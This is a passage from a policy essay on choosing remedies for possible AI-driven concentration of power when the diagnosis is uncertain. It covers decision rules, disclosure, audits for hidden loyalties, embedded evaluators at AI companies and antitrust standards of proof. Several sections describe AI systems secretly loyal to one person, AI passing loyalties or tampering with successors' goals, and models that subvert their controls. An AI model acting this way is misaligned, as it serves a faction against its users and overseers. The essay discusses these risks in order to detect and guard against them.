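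Manski also suggests using both options. A health service unsure which of two treatments is better can give each to some of its patients, so that it never gives everyone the worse one. To minimise the largest regret between treatments A and B, it should give B to a share M(B) / [M(A) + M(B)] of patients, where M(B) is the most that could be lost by wrongly giving everyone A, and M(A) is the most that could be lost by wrongly giving everyone B. If A is transfers and B is a break-up, B's share is 70/108, or about 65%, and the largest regret falls to just under 25.

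But his formula treats the total loss as an average over separate people, while one actor's political power can depend on what happens to others. If the government broke up two of the three firms, the third might take their place. The government could instead choose with a weighted coin, which Savage's version of the rule permits. Giving the break-up a one-in-three chance and the package a two-in-three chance would reduce the largest *average* regret to about 17. But the country would toss the coin only once, and it is hard to imagine voters accepting the result.

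### Preparing for the worst case

Maximin has serious defenders in special circumstances, despite its bad reputation among economists. *‘We simply do not know’* sets out three conditions for using it, from the philosopher John Rawls: people can't assign reliable probabilities, they care little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and the other options could lead to results they can hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets the player shot, and the other pays $50 or gets him a slap on the wrist. Almost anyone who had no idea of the odds would choose the second gamble and give up the chance of an extra $50.

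The original table doesn't meet these conditions. A break-up's worst loss is only 5 lower than the package's, and a break-up adds 32 to the country's loss if the firms are harmless. The tenfold table comes much closer to meeting them, because the extra 32 is small next to the 250 that a break-up saves if the firms are dangerous, and entrenched domination is certainly a result that people can hardly accept.

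In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls the rule a "terrible idea" for regulation in general, though attractive under certain conditions. One reason, given in the later essay, is that a country may face ten or twenty possible catastrophes of unknown probability, as well as many lesser dangers that are quite likely. If it spends whatever it takes to remove each worst case, it may have nothing left after the first. The imagined country also has to worry about pandemics and wars, and a government that spent all its money and political support on the three firms would be less ready for either.

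Maximin can also make evidence useless. Savage imagined a man who suspects his ladder is defective. If he throws it away and buys a new one, he loses 1 whether or not the old one was sound. If he uses it, he gains 1 if it is sound and loses 10 if it isn't. If he cares only about the worst outcome, he throws the ladder away however many tests suggest that it is fine.

The tenfold table has the same structure. Suppose the government could run an investigation that was right 90% of the time, and planned to break up the firms if it found them dangerous and adopt the package if it didn't. If the firms were dangerous, the investigation would miss this one time in ten, and the average loss would be 225. Breaking up the firms without an investigation would lose 200. Under maximin, the government should therefore ignore the investigation, as it should any investigation that ever missed a dangerous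 firm. Minimax regret is more sensible here. The largest average regret from following the investigation is 25, compared with 38 from breaking up the firms regardless.

Sunstein recommends maximin when the worst case is much worse than the alternatives and avoiding it requires giving up fairly little. That is reasonable, but a government that has checked both conditions is already weighing losses against gains, so the rule adds little to its analysis.

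### Robust decision making

All these rules require a finished table. Analysts who use robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at the research institute RAND, start by doubting the table itself. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) argues that the search for better predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous, and that analysts should try to improve decisions instead.

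Analysts using the method first list the available policies and everything they are unsure about. They then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions and look for what a policy's failures have in common. They use this to improve the policy, then test it again. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early study of how to cut greenhouse gas emissions, which compared carbon taxes, subsidies for cleaner technology and a combination of the two in 1,611 possible futures. The combination did better than taxes alone if severe climate damage and certain departures from textbook economics, such as technologies that get cheaper as more people adopt them, were both reasonably likely.

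In this approach, a policy is robust if it does reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, which often means having small regret in most of them. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that nobody has specified how small the regret must be. They also worry that counting futures implicitly introduces probabilities, though they think there may be an answer to this.

Whoever lists the futures can decide which remedy looks more robust, as a small example with the three firms shows. Suppose one future has benign relative decline and five have emerging concentration, with losses half, one, two, five and ten times those in the original table. A remedy passes in a future if its regret is at most 30. The package passes in three futures and the break-up in five, so the break-up looks more robust. But if someone divides benign relative decline into five futures with different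 rates of economic growth but the same losses, the package looks more robust. It now passes in seven of the ten futures, and the break-up still passes in only five.

The method has little track record. Mogensen and Thorstad note that it is recent and that many of the policies it has informed will take decades to play out. Studies so far have mostly looked at how people use and perceive the method.

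Its main value is probably in showing where a policy fails. In the miniature version, the package fails whenever domination is at least twice as bad as the original table assumes. In the tenfold table, the package prevents 64% of the loss that a break-up would prevent, but it would have to prevent about 95% to win under minimax regret. A government that learned this could try to strengthen the package, or at least stop describing it as safe. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, also hopes that working through many models together can repair relations between experts, officials and the public. It might at least show ministers who disagree about p whether they also disagree about the remedy.

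### Tiny chances of enormous losses

If losses can be multiplied by ten, they can also be multiplied by a million, and someone who counts every future generation living under an entrenched ruler might well think they should be. The government should then prefer a break-up to the package if the chance that the firms are dangerous is above about one in 800,000. No investigation could bring the chance below that, so the evidence would no longer affect the decision, and much the same argument could justify breaking up almost any large company.

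Switching to another rule doesn't help, because maximin and minimax regret both ignore probability. In the tenfold table, both rules lead to choosing a break-up even if the chance of emerging concentration is one in a billion. Gardiner's answer, as Sunstein reports it, is to consider only credible threats. This is sensible, but deciding which threats are credible requires a rough judgement of probability.

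A better reply is that M in the threshold formula is the loss a remedy *prevents*, which may be much less than the loss from domination. Suppose the same few shareholders would control all the pieces after a break-up, so the loss in the tenfold table would fall only from 900 to 880. M would then be 20 instead of 700, and the threshold for preferring a break-up to transfers would rise from 5% to 66%.

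A break-up could also lead to enormous losses, since it might make AI companies race harder. If that raised the chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 10,000 by one percentage point, it would add 100 to the break-up's expected loss under either diagnosis. In the tenfold table, the probability at which a break-up beats the package would rise from 11% to 47%. Since either choice carries a small chance of disaster, the government has to compare the two risks rather than let one settle the question, even though its estimates of both will be poor.

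These replies don't entirely remove the difficulty. If a remedy would prevent permanent domination and had no comparable danger of its own, even a low probability of domination would be a good reason to adopt it. That seems right for a probability of 1%, but an estimate of one in 800,000 is more likely to be mistaken than to be a good guide to policy.

### Whether freedom and income share a scale

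The tables combine lost income and lost freedom into a single number, which many people will think is a mistake. A citizen who has to flatter the owner of an AI company to keep her newspaper running has lost freedom rather than money, and it isn't obvious that any sum would make up for it. Sunstein concedes that even a rough weighing of costs and benefits requires some idea of *how much* worse one outcome is than another, which people sometimes lack.

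Maximin is less demanding because it requires only a ranking. In the original table, a government using it would only have to decide whether a needless break-up (40) was worse than leaving a real concentration to the package (45). But people who can't compare freedom with income will find that question just as hard.

Giving freedom absolute priority, as some would, means that even a one-in-a-billion increase in the risk of domination outweighs any gain in income, which is the previous problem in a worse form. This priority would not always favour a control remedy either, because the officials who exercise the control might come to dominate people themselves. Few governments could ignore people's incomes entirely, but one that cared only about whether the country ended up dominated could choose the remedy that made this least likely. It would need no scale, which Savage notes is true of problems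 with only two outcomes.

Lempert's method is more practical because it lets analysts report several objectives separately. They could show the legislature how much income each remedy would cost and how many ministries, courts and newspapers could still defy the firms. This would rule out any remedy that was worse than another on every objective. The legislature would have to make the remaining trade-offs itself, as it already does when it decides how much to spend on courts or elections.

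The threshold formula can help if legislators start with p, the probability that the firms are dangerous, and work out how much worse M must be than F. Acting is worthwhile when M is more than (1 − p)/p times F. If they think there is a 20% chance that the firms are dangerous, that ratio is 4, so they have to decide whether failing to stop a real concentration of power would be more than four times as bad as breaking up three harmless companies. They can answer without putting a number on freedom, and people with very different ideas about what freedom is worth may still agree.

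## Remedies that help under either diagnosis

The mixed package looked good in the invented tables because its losses were fairly low under both diagnoses. Whether any real measure performs like that depends on how it works. A government that can't yet tell benign relative decline from emerging concentration can ask three things about each proposal:

- *Does it do some good if the shift is benign?* People whose share of income is falling, but who still have their rights, should gain something from it at a modest cost.
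- *Does it weaken domination if domination is emerging?* It should make it easier to leave the powerful, overrule them or punish them, or else keep them from getting the means to ignore everyone.
- *Does it avoid creating a new unaccountable holder of power?* If it takes control from a firm and gives it to a minister whom nobody can check, people have only changed masters.

Rose Hadshar, who wrote 80,000 Hours' guide to extreme power concentration, called for something similar in 2025. She observed that people working on the problem often choose measures that address only one of the ways it could come about: deliberate power grabs, gradual disempowerment, or the "intelligence curse", in which a government that lives on AI revenue loses its reasons to look after its people. Hadshar wanted more attention to measures that help with all of these, since nobody knows which is most important. She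 suggested transparency about who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power.

Hadshar was comparing different routes to concentrated power, so a measure could meet her standard and still waste money if no concentration were under way. Being useful in a benign decline is therefore an extra requirement, which her own candidate meets fairly well.

### Disclosure of capabilities and computing power

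A disclosure rule would make AI developers report what their best systems can do, including unreleased ones, and how much computing power each large user has. Computing power matters because it determines how much AI labour someone commands. An excellent model that serves as a clever assistant on one chip could do the work of a large government department on a million chips. Computing power on that scale is also hard to hide, because it takes warehouses full of chips and a great deal of electricity.

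Suppose one of the imagined country's three firms reports that 60% of its computing power serves customers, 30% goes to research and 10% to "internal projects". A year later the figures are 30%, 30% and 40%. The firm may simply have started using AI for its own accounts and marketing, or it might be preparing to operate without customers or staff. Without the rule, nobody outside the firm would have known to ask about the change.

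In a benign decline, the reports would help the tax office find the profits it needs to pay for transfers, and customers would learn whether the firms kept much better models for themselves than they sold. Against emerging concentration, disclosure is only as useful as the ability of voters, courts and rivals to act on it. If the reports go only to one minister, they give him a list of the systems most worth seizing. He gains much less if opposition legislators and the public see the same figures.

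Developers have honest reasons for secrecy as well as bad ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up AI research at the developer Anthropic. This is some of the most useful information outsiders could have for judging whether one developer might pull ahead of the rest. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove information that could help other developers move faster. That is a respectable reason if racing is dangerous, but a firm that wanted to protect its lead would give the same one, and readers of the published version can't tell which motive led to the redactions.

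Rival firms will sometimes let the same outsider examine them. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and shared non-public information about their own use of AI. The companies approved what METR disclosed, but METR reported that, except where it noted otherwise, they had held back nothing important to its conclusions. METR was looking for AI agents that might misbehave, but an investigator looking for executives who might misuse obedient agents would start with much the same information about what the unreleased models can do and how the company uses them.

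### Audits for hidden loyalties

80,000 Hours describes AI systems with "secret loyalties", which would appear to work as intended but further the aims of one person or a small group. If such a system helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. The army and government ministries might eventually install models that all served the same person, without anyone there agreeing to it.

To look for this, an auditor could search the training data for examples that favour a particular person, or stage situations in which that person's interests conflict with the user's and see whose interests the model's behaviour serves. The auditor could also examine the model's internal workings, or check whether a single employee could alter its training without a colleague noticing.

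These audits would be worth having even if the decline were entirely benign. The tax office would want to know whether its AI system favours the company that built it, even when only the next contract is at stake. 80,000 Hours also notes that audits make it harder for AI systems to tamper with their successors' goals, which is a separate danger from a human power grab.

If domination is emerging, the audits could block an especially dangerous route to it. A ruler with secretly loyal AI systems throughout the state would not have to win over soldiers, judges or voters. The audits would leave other routes open and would not be reliable even here. 80,000 Hours warns that even rigorous testing may miss such loyalties, particularly if one company's AI is far more sophisticated than the auditors'.

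The loyalty may also be open. A government could openly train its military AI to obey the head of state rather than the law, and an auditor searching for hidden loyalties would correctly report none. So the auditor also needs a standard for what the system should do, such as refusing unlawful orders no matter who gives them. 80,000 Hours suggests training AI to follow the law and having testers look for ways a model's written rules of behaviour would let it assist a power grab.

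The right to inspect a model for hidden loyalties is of little use to a would-be ruler. The greater risk is that an auditor friendly to him passes a model that ought to fail. Having at least two auditors, appointed by different people, would make this harder to arrange.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have recently begun to work inside the leading AI companies. So far they have mostly examined whether the models are safe, but their work gives some idea of the obstacles an audit of power would face.

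In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic gave the six-member team equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic explained that it wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish facts that would help criminals or competitors, so it lets outsiders see those facts and report their conclusions.

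Anthropic has now given up its veto over METR's reports, though it can still require some redactions, as Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This is an improvement on the earlier terms, which let Anthropic veto publication altogether. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under those earlier terms in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

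Anthropic removed nothing from the earlier review, which it could have vetoed, but removed most of the best evidence from the assessment METR published three weeks after the October announcement. This is probably because the earlier reviewers had read only a report that Anthropic wrote, and so knew little that it would want to keep confidential. When evaluators see more, there is more to redact, so better access can leave the public taking more on trust. METR may at least say whether its findings depend on something Anthropic removed.

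OpenAI has given its evaluators less freedom. In September it published principles for outside assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them.
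- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards.
- Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will mainly advise OpenAI's own researchers. To Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, this looks a lot like contract work.

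According to terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits publicly as essential to the deal.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* discloses the pilot's terms. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Transluce can report what OpenAI refused, and it will send an unredacted version of its findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But it can't publish results about models OpenAI uses only internally, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

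OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September, so Mowshowitz concludes that the company hasn't kept its word. Safety researchers interviewed for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also thought the programme fell far short of the promise. Mowshowitz is still pleased that the programme exists and has credible partners, given that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

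For anyone worried about domination, the ban on publishing results about internal models is the worst of these limits. A company's power over everyone else would come largely from systems that nobody else has, and Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about those. The choice of questions is another weakness, because Apollo will check whether models covertly work against their developer's intentions, and a model secretly loyal to the chief executive might be doing what its developer intended. Evaluators who read enough training data could find such a loyalty, though Apollo hasn't set out to look for it.

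The companies also agreed to all this voluntarily. An evaluator whom a company can send home is only a weak check on what the company can do at will. The evaluators' presence still discourages misbehavior, because a company that suddenly expelled METR would have to explain itself to its staff, its customers and the legislature. A court-enforceable law requiring every large developer to admit evaluators would make the arrangement a proper control remedy.

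Even then, somebody has to act on what the evaluators find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. The evaluators are at least unlikely to become a new centre of power, since METR, for example, can't order Anthropic to do anything.

### Whistleblowers and independent access

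People inside a company or ministry usually learn of a plot long before any evaluator does. 80,000 Hours recommends stronger protection for whistleblowers because it would make it harder for insiders to conspire and for executives to suppress employees' concerns. A good law would bar employers from punishing staff who report misconduct, override confidentiality agreements that would silence them, and let them report to someone other than their own boss or a minister who might be involved.

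Protecting employees who report misconduct costs little, and it would be worth the expense even if the decline is benign, because it would expose ordinary fraud and unsafe products. But the law has to cover the relevant kinds of misconduct. California's 2025 law on advanced AI protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, which it defines in terms of incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. An engineer who discovered that a model secretly favoured her chief executive might have trouble showing that it posed such a risk.

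Whistleblowing also requires people who can report wrongdoing. If a firm replaces 9,000 of its 10,000 employees with AI, far fewer people might notice something wrong, and the executives can choose the remaining thousand for their loyalty. So whistleblowing is most useful early, when a government is least sure that it needs a remedy.

Legislators, judges and auditors need to follow what the firms are doing, but they may be unable to if the firms have much better AI. 80,000 Hours proposes sharing the best capabilities widely where that is safe, and otherwise giving access to several trusted institutions, such as Congress and auditors.

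In the imagined country, the firm that delayed obeying a court order for two years might have told the court that it needed that long to open its records because they were spread across thousands of systems. A judge with an ordinary staff could not check this, but one with AI as good as the firm's could have it plan the search and might find that the job takes a month. Even if nobody is seeking power, such AI would help courts settle disputes faster and could help legislators write better laws.

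The help is much less useful if it comes from the firm under investigation, which could switch it off or supply a version biased in the firm's favor. It would be safer for the court to run a copy on its own computers and compare the answers with those from a rival firm's model. But each extra copy of a dangerous model is another that thieves could steal.

This access could create a new problem, depending on how a government distributes it. Giving the best AI to "the government" would in practice give most of it to the executive branch, which already controls the police and the army. The opposition, the courts and the auditors each need access that the president can't cancel. 80,000 Hours applies the same reasoning internationally and suggests building data centres in democracies other than the United States, so that more countries could run AI for themselves.

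### Being able to leave

Portability weakens domination directly by making it easier to leave a supplier. A right to portability would have to cover customers' data, their instructions and any custom version of a model, all in a form that another supplier can use. The European Union's Data Act has a similar rule for cloud computing, and has required providers to help customers switch since September 2025.

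Suppose it would cost the imagined country's tax office $60 million, in retraining and lost work, to move to an equally good supplier. Its present supplier could then overcharge it by almost $60 million in total before it would be worth leaving. The supplier could instead demand a favour that the office would pay almost $60 million to avoid granting, such as quietly ending an audit. If portability cuts the cost of moving to $6 million, both the possible overcharge and the supplier's hold over the office shrink by nine-tenths. In a benign decline, this would give people cheaper public services, and if a firm had been using its position to steer ministries, it would lose much of its leverage.

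All this assumes that another supplier will take the customer. In the version of the country where neither rival would bid for the tax office's work, the office's right to take its data elsewhere would have been nearly useless. The government could require AI firms to accept customers on equal terms, as many countries have long required railways and telephone companies to do. But a firm that wants to refuse a customer can always quote a price it knows nobody will pay. A ministry would therefore be wise to keep an older model running on its own machines, even if it is slower than the best models, as long as it can send out tax bills.

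AI companies train their models on what journalists, scientists, artists and ordinary users produce. One writer who withholds her work makes no difference, and because anyone can copy information almost for free, a competitive market pushes its price towards zero. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that such people form organisations to negotiate for all of them over payment, what AI companies must report, and how the companies may use the data. The aim is to replace the leverage workers once had from threatening to stop work.

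The payments would be welcome in a benign decline, though mostly to people in a few professions. If domination were emerging, the organisations could withhold data from a firm that abused its position. For example, all the country's newspapers might withhold theirs if a firm cut one of them off.

It is uncertain how much this threat would hurt a firm. Its existing models would keep working, and if future models can learn mainly from AI-generated data, a boycott by people will lose its force just as a strike does. Courts may also treat an agreement among competing sellers as an illegal cartel, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments to state which joint ventures they will allow. An organisation that controlled the data of millions of people would also need oversight.

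They doubt that top-down regulation will be enough, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. This criticism is fair for nearly every remedy that requires a new law. It also applies to their own proposal to the extent that bargaining needs the government's permission, but groups of authors and scientists can begin organising without it.

### Money in politics and votes in companies

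Limits on political donations and lobbying are the traditional way to keep rich people from buying control of the government. They do moderate good in any society with large fortunes, and they would weaken domination if it was developing through bought influence.

AI opens ways around campaign finance limits. 80,000 Hours imagines companies offering members of Congress both money and superhuman AI to help with their re-election campaigns. A cap on cash would miss the AI help unless it counted those services at the price anyone else would pay, which is hard to estimate for a system that isn't for sale. The limits also don't stop a firm from getting its way by threatening to withdraw a service. In the United States they face a legal obstacle too, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Citizens United* (2010) that the government can't restrict what companies spend on elections independently of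 the candidates.

Incumbent politicians write these rules. They may set limits so low that a challenger can't afford to become known, or have an agency enforce them mainly against opponents. These risks are a reason to apply the limits equally to everyone and to let a court rather than a minister decide who has broken them, but not much of a reason to have no limits.

Ownership stakes come closer to being both a transfer remedy and a control remedy. If every citizen owned part of the three firms, dividends would replace some of the lost wages, and shareholder votes would give citizens a say in who runs the firms. Suppose the firms pay dividends equal to 20% of national income and citizens own 30% of the shares. Citizens would then receive 6% of national income, or about a quarter of the 25 percentage points that workers in the imagined country have lost.

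Citizens' votes may be worth far less than their dividends. Many technology companies give their founders shares with extra votes, and Mark Zuckerberg has long controlled most of the votes at Meta with a small minority of its stock. If a founder owns 15 of every 100 shares, and his shares carry ten votes each while all others carry one, he has 150 of the 235 votes, or about 64%. Citizens with 30 shares, twice as many as he has, would have about 13% of the votes and could not remove any director against his wishes. So a law that gave people shares would also have to limit how many votes anyone else's shares could carry.

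Somebody must then cast the citizens' votes. If the finance minister does it, a measure meant to spread power will have given one official influence over all three firms. If 40 million people vote individually, most will have no time to study the candidates, and many will ask an AI adviser built by one of the three firms. Several independent funds might work better, with each citizen free to move her stake between them. The funds' managers would have power over the firms, but they could lose it if enough citizens moved their stakes elsewhere.

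Voting stakes could therefore be one of the best remedies under either diagnosis or a poor one, depending on the detailed provisions of the bill. The stakes also leave out anyone who isn't a citizen, including people in other countries who depend on the same three firms.

### Whether cash payments protect democracy

Cash is the obvious remedy for a benign decline. It reaches people quickly, they can spend it on whatever they need, and a government can increase or reduce it without reorganising an industry. But if the diagnosis is wrong, cash may make matters worse by leaving people dependent on a single provider, like the patient with only one doctor.

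The risk that a state payment will discourage dissent grows with the share of a family's income it provides. A family that gets nine-tenths of its income from the state has more reason to hesitate before joining a protest than one that gets a tenth, even if the minister in charge has never threatened anyone and never would.

Timcke (2025), in *AI, Inequality, and Democratic Backsliding*, argues that redistribution itself protects democracy, for two reasons. People are more likely to take part in politics when they believe they have a chance of economic success and are getting a fair share. And the rich can outbid everyone else for influence over politicians and the media, so reducing their wealth reduces their influence, whatever they intended to do with it. If so, redistribution would remedy domination as well as low incomes.

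The first reason is plausible, and it fits the link Rau and Stokes found between inequality and democratic erosion. People who fear hunger are also poorly placed to stand up to anyone, so a payment may leave them freer than before even if it creates some dependence. But a feeling of fairness protects democracy only while voters can still remove the government. People might be content with their share and keep voting in elections that no longer decide who governs.

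Timcke's point about outbidding supports taxing the rich more clearly than it supports sending cheques to everyone else. The taxes would have to be very large to prevent outbidding. An AI owner worth $200 billion who loses half of it to tax can still far outspend any ordinary citizen, and may not have to cut his political spending at all.

Timcke thinks the deeper problem is who owns and controls the technology, and he prioritises two remedies other than cash payments. The first is to tax the hiring and training of workers at the same rate as investment in equipment and software, so that the tax system doesn't reward firms for cutting labour. This could slow the loss of workers' bargaining power, which would help under either diagnosis, but it won't stop the loss if AI can do the work for a hundredth of the wage. The second is to give workers and citizens property rights over their data,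 similar to those that Vincent and colleagues' proposal would need.

Redistribution can protect democracy, but a monthly payment that a minister controls is a weak way to do it. Better design could fix some of this weakness. A legislature could write the payment into the constitution, set the amount by a formula, and have a court rather than a ministry settle disputes about who qualifies. It could also pay from a fund whose trustees serve long terms and answer to different parties, or give people capital that they own outright, as Davidson suggested. These measures wouldn't stop a government that no longer obeyed courts, but they would make the payments much harder to use as a quiet threat.

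### When oversight shifts power to the state

Closer government supervision of overly powerful firms does some good in a benign decline, because a competent agency can catch dangerous products and false claims. But 80,000 Hours warns that officials could use the control this gives them over the firms to seize power themselves.

An official with enough authority over AI firms could refuse to license a new model until its maker trained it to favour him. He could learn which unreleased systems were best at hacking or surveillance and demand them for his own department. If he also chose the systems for the army, he could insist that they obey him personally. He would do much of this with powers the legislature gave him to protect the public.

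The guide's story about the president who dropped his objection to a merger shows how supervision could fail even to restrain the firms. The American government, afraid of falling behind China, merges the country's AI development into one classified project under a council of officials and executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. Within a few years, executives are steering the decisions of the council that was supposed to restrain them. The story is invented and is not evidence of how likely such an outcome is, but a worried government might take each step in it for good reasons.

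The government choosing the remedies may also be part of the problem. A minister who is gaining power through AI may propose giving himself more authority over it, which would be the worst available response.

A country can reduce this danger by separating the right to inspect from the right to give orders. An inspector who can read a firm's records but can't command it has little to gain from abusing the job. A regulator who can give orders should have to publish them, defend them in court and periodically persuade the legislature to renew the power. 80,000 Hours adds that contracts between AI companies and governments should prevent any one party from getting too much influence. Dividing authority causes delay, which could matter a great deal if a firm's systems improve every month and the regulator needs a year to win a case.

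### The remedies compared

| Remedy | Good it does if the shift is benign | Effect if domination is emerging | Risk of a new unaccountable power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of capabilities and computing power | Better taxation, better-informed customers | Useful if courts, voters or rivals can still act | Low, unless one official gets all the reports |
| Audits for hidden loyalties | Expose biased or faulty models | Block one dangerous route, but miss open loyalty to a ruler | Low with several auditors |
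| Embedded evaluators on 2026 terms | Find safety problems | Weak, because companies control access and redactions | Very low |
| Whistleblower protection | Exposes fraud and unsafe products | Strong while a firm still has many employees | Very low |
| Best AI for legislatures, courts and auditors | Better laws, faster rulings | Strong if they run it independently of the firms | High if the executive controls it all |
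| Portability | Lower prices | Strong if a rival will take the customer | Very low |
| Collective bargaining over data | Income for some professions | Uncertain, since firms may not need new data | Moderate, from large bargaining organisations |
| Limits on donations and lobbying | Fairer elections | Close one channel of influence | Moderate, since incumbents write the rules |
| Shares that carry votes | Dividends | Strong if the votes can remove directors | High if a minister casts the votes |
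| Cash payments | Large and immediate | Little, and may deepen dependence | High if the payer can stop them |
| Oversight by a single agency | Safer products | Restrains firms but may empower officials | High |

Several of these remedies do little on their own. In the case of the newspaper that lost its AI service in the week before an election, an engineer with strong whistleblower protection might have revealed that a manager cut off the service deliberately. That would have helped the paper only if another firm had been required to serve it, and would have deterred other managers only if a court could check the original provider's records and impose a serious penalty.

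A government can also adopt most of these measures without accusing anyone. Legislators who disagree about whether the three firms are dangerous can still agree that the tax office should be able to change supplier and that employees should be able to report a crime. Such laws are much less likely than a break-up to turn a false alarm into a scramble for power, because a portability rule gives a firm no reason to think anyone plans to seize its systems.

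## How strong a remedy an uncertain diagnosis can justify

A country that has adopted the cheap and fairly safe measures still has to decide whether to go further. Breaking up the three firms could do a lot of good if they are becoming too powerful, but a lot of harm if they aren't. Competition authorities often face a similar choice. Even after they prove that a company broke the law, they have to choose a remedy, and they may be much less sure of the remedy than of the offence.

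### Two chances to be wrong

Easterbrook added up the costs of mistakes to decide when a court should condemn a business practice. In *Designing Remedies for Digital Markets*, Lancieri and Pereira Neto (2021) extend his method to remedies. They argue that an authority can correctly condemn a practice and still choose a remedy that is too weak to help, or so sweeping that it harms the public. They call their approach a "compounded error-cost framework" because the risk of choosing the wrong remedy adds to the risk of making the wrong finding.

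Suppose an authority is 70% sure that a firm is illegally shutting out rivals and, if it is, 60% sure that the planned remedy is about the right size. The authority then has a 42% chance of being right about both. The worst overreaction would be a sweeping remedy against a firm that had done nothing wrong, so Lancieri and Pereira Neto want authorities to take less risk of an excessive remedy when they are less sure that the firm broke the law. An authority testing a new theory about an ambiguous practice should order a narrow remedy. If the practice is well known to harm competition, has no good business reason and has let one company take over a market, the authority should start with a stringent remedy and accept that it may go too far. In both cases, it should monitor the effects and adjust the remedy.

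According to an article in the online magazine ProMarket, an authority can begin with a broad remedy if it is confident that a narrow one would fail, for instance because lawsuits are too slow or more competition wouldn't solve the problem. But it should explain why it is taking the bigger risk.

They also argue that authorities give remedies very little thought. In the European Commission's 327-page decision against Google over its Android phone software, 311 pages establish that Google broke the law and 3 describe what it should do to restore competition. In an earlier case about Google's shopping service, the figures were 203 and 4. The page counts exaggerate the neglect a little, since an authority has to prove an offence in detail but needs only a sentence to order a company to stop. The failures they describe are better evidence. After European authorities banned contracts that made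 hotels give certain travel sites their best price, a review found that almost no hotel knew about the ban or had acted on it. Microsoft failed to show users a choice of browsers, as it was supposed to, and nobody noticed for more than a year.

The chance that a remedy will fail can change which one a government should choose. In the original invented table, which assumes a break-up works, the break-up beats the mixed package once the chance of emerging concentration is above 56%. If there is instead a one-in-five chance that the break-up fails completely and the country loses 90, as it would with transfers alone, its average loss under emerging concentration rises from 20 to 34. The government should then prefer it to the package only if the chance of emerging concentration is above 74%.

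The pairing rule is less useful when the finding is doubtful and the possible harm is enormous, because the doubt favors starting with a narrow remedy while the harm favors starting with a broad one. An AI-driven power shift may well be such a case, and a government would have to weigh the doubt against the harm with something like the threshold formula.

### How much proof to demand

A government can also make one mistake less common, and the other more common, by changing how much proof it requires. In most American civil cases, the side bringing the case must show that its claim is more likely true than not. That standard makes sense if the two mistakes are about equally harmful, which is when the threshold formula gives 50%.

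A more-likely-than-not standard of proof could be very demanding for emerging concentration. In the earlier illustration, 100 of 1,000 country-years are eroding, and a test with the cut-off in the middle is right 72% of the time. A government that acted only when erosion was more likely than not would catch about 10 of the 100 real cases and raise six or seven false alarms. If it acted whenever the probability was above 12%, the threshold for the mixed package in the original table, it would catch about two-thirds of the real cases but raise about 200 false alarms. The standard of proof should therefore depend on the remedy, because that many false alarms would be intolerable if each led to a break-up but might be acceptable if each led to an audit.

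A standard of proof also affects what people do before anyone investigates them. In *Optimal Standards of Proof in Antitrust*, Murat Mungan and Joshua Wright consider a firm that can do something harmful, do something unusually useful, or carry on as usual. If courts convict too easily, the firm may carry on as usual to be safe, and the public loses the innovation. Their model therefore gives a reason to demand more proof than the ordinary civil standard requires.

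This is a reasonable worry about AI companies, which might hold back a better model if its success could get them broken up. It is much weaker for officials. The country loses very little if a defence minister decides not to put every military AI system under his personal command for fear that it might look like a plot.

### Interim measures

Authorities can sometimes act before they have made a finding. The European Commission can order interim measures if it has a preliminary case against a company and waiting could do serious and irreparable damage to competition. It rarely does so. Its 2019 order against the chipmaker Broadcom was the first in 18 years. American courts can issue preliminary injunctions for similar reasons.

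Lancieri and Pereira Neto think interim measures should be more targeted than final ones because authorities usually know less when they impose them. That seems right, but a targeted order can still be powerful. In the imagined country, a court could order the firm that supplied the newspaper to restore its service for six months and preserve all its records while officials investigate. If the failure was an accident, the firm loses almost nothing. If somebody cut the newspaper off on purpose, the order lets it be heard again before the election instead of two years after it.

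An order to restore service would also test whether courts can still compel the firm to act. Compliance within a day would show that they can, while stalling would give the government better evidence of emerging concentration than any income figure could. But the order is useful only if a judge can issue it quickly and the firm can't get it suspended during a long appeal.

### Rules that need no finding of harm

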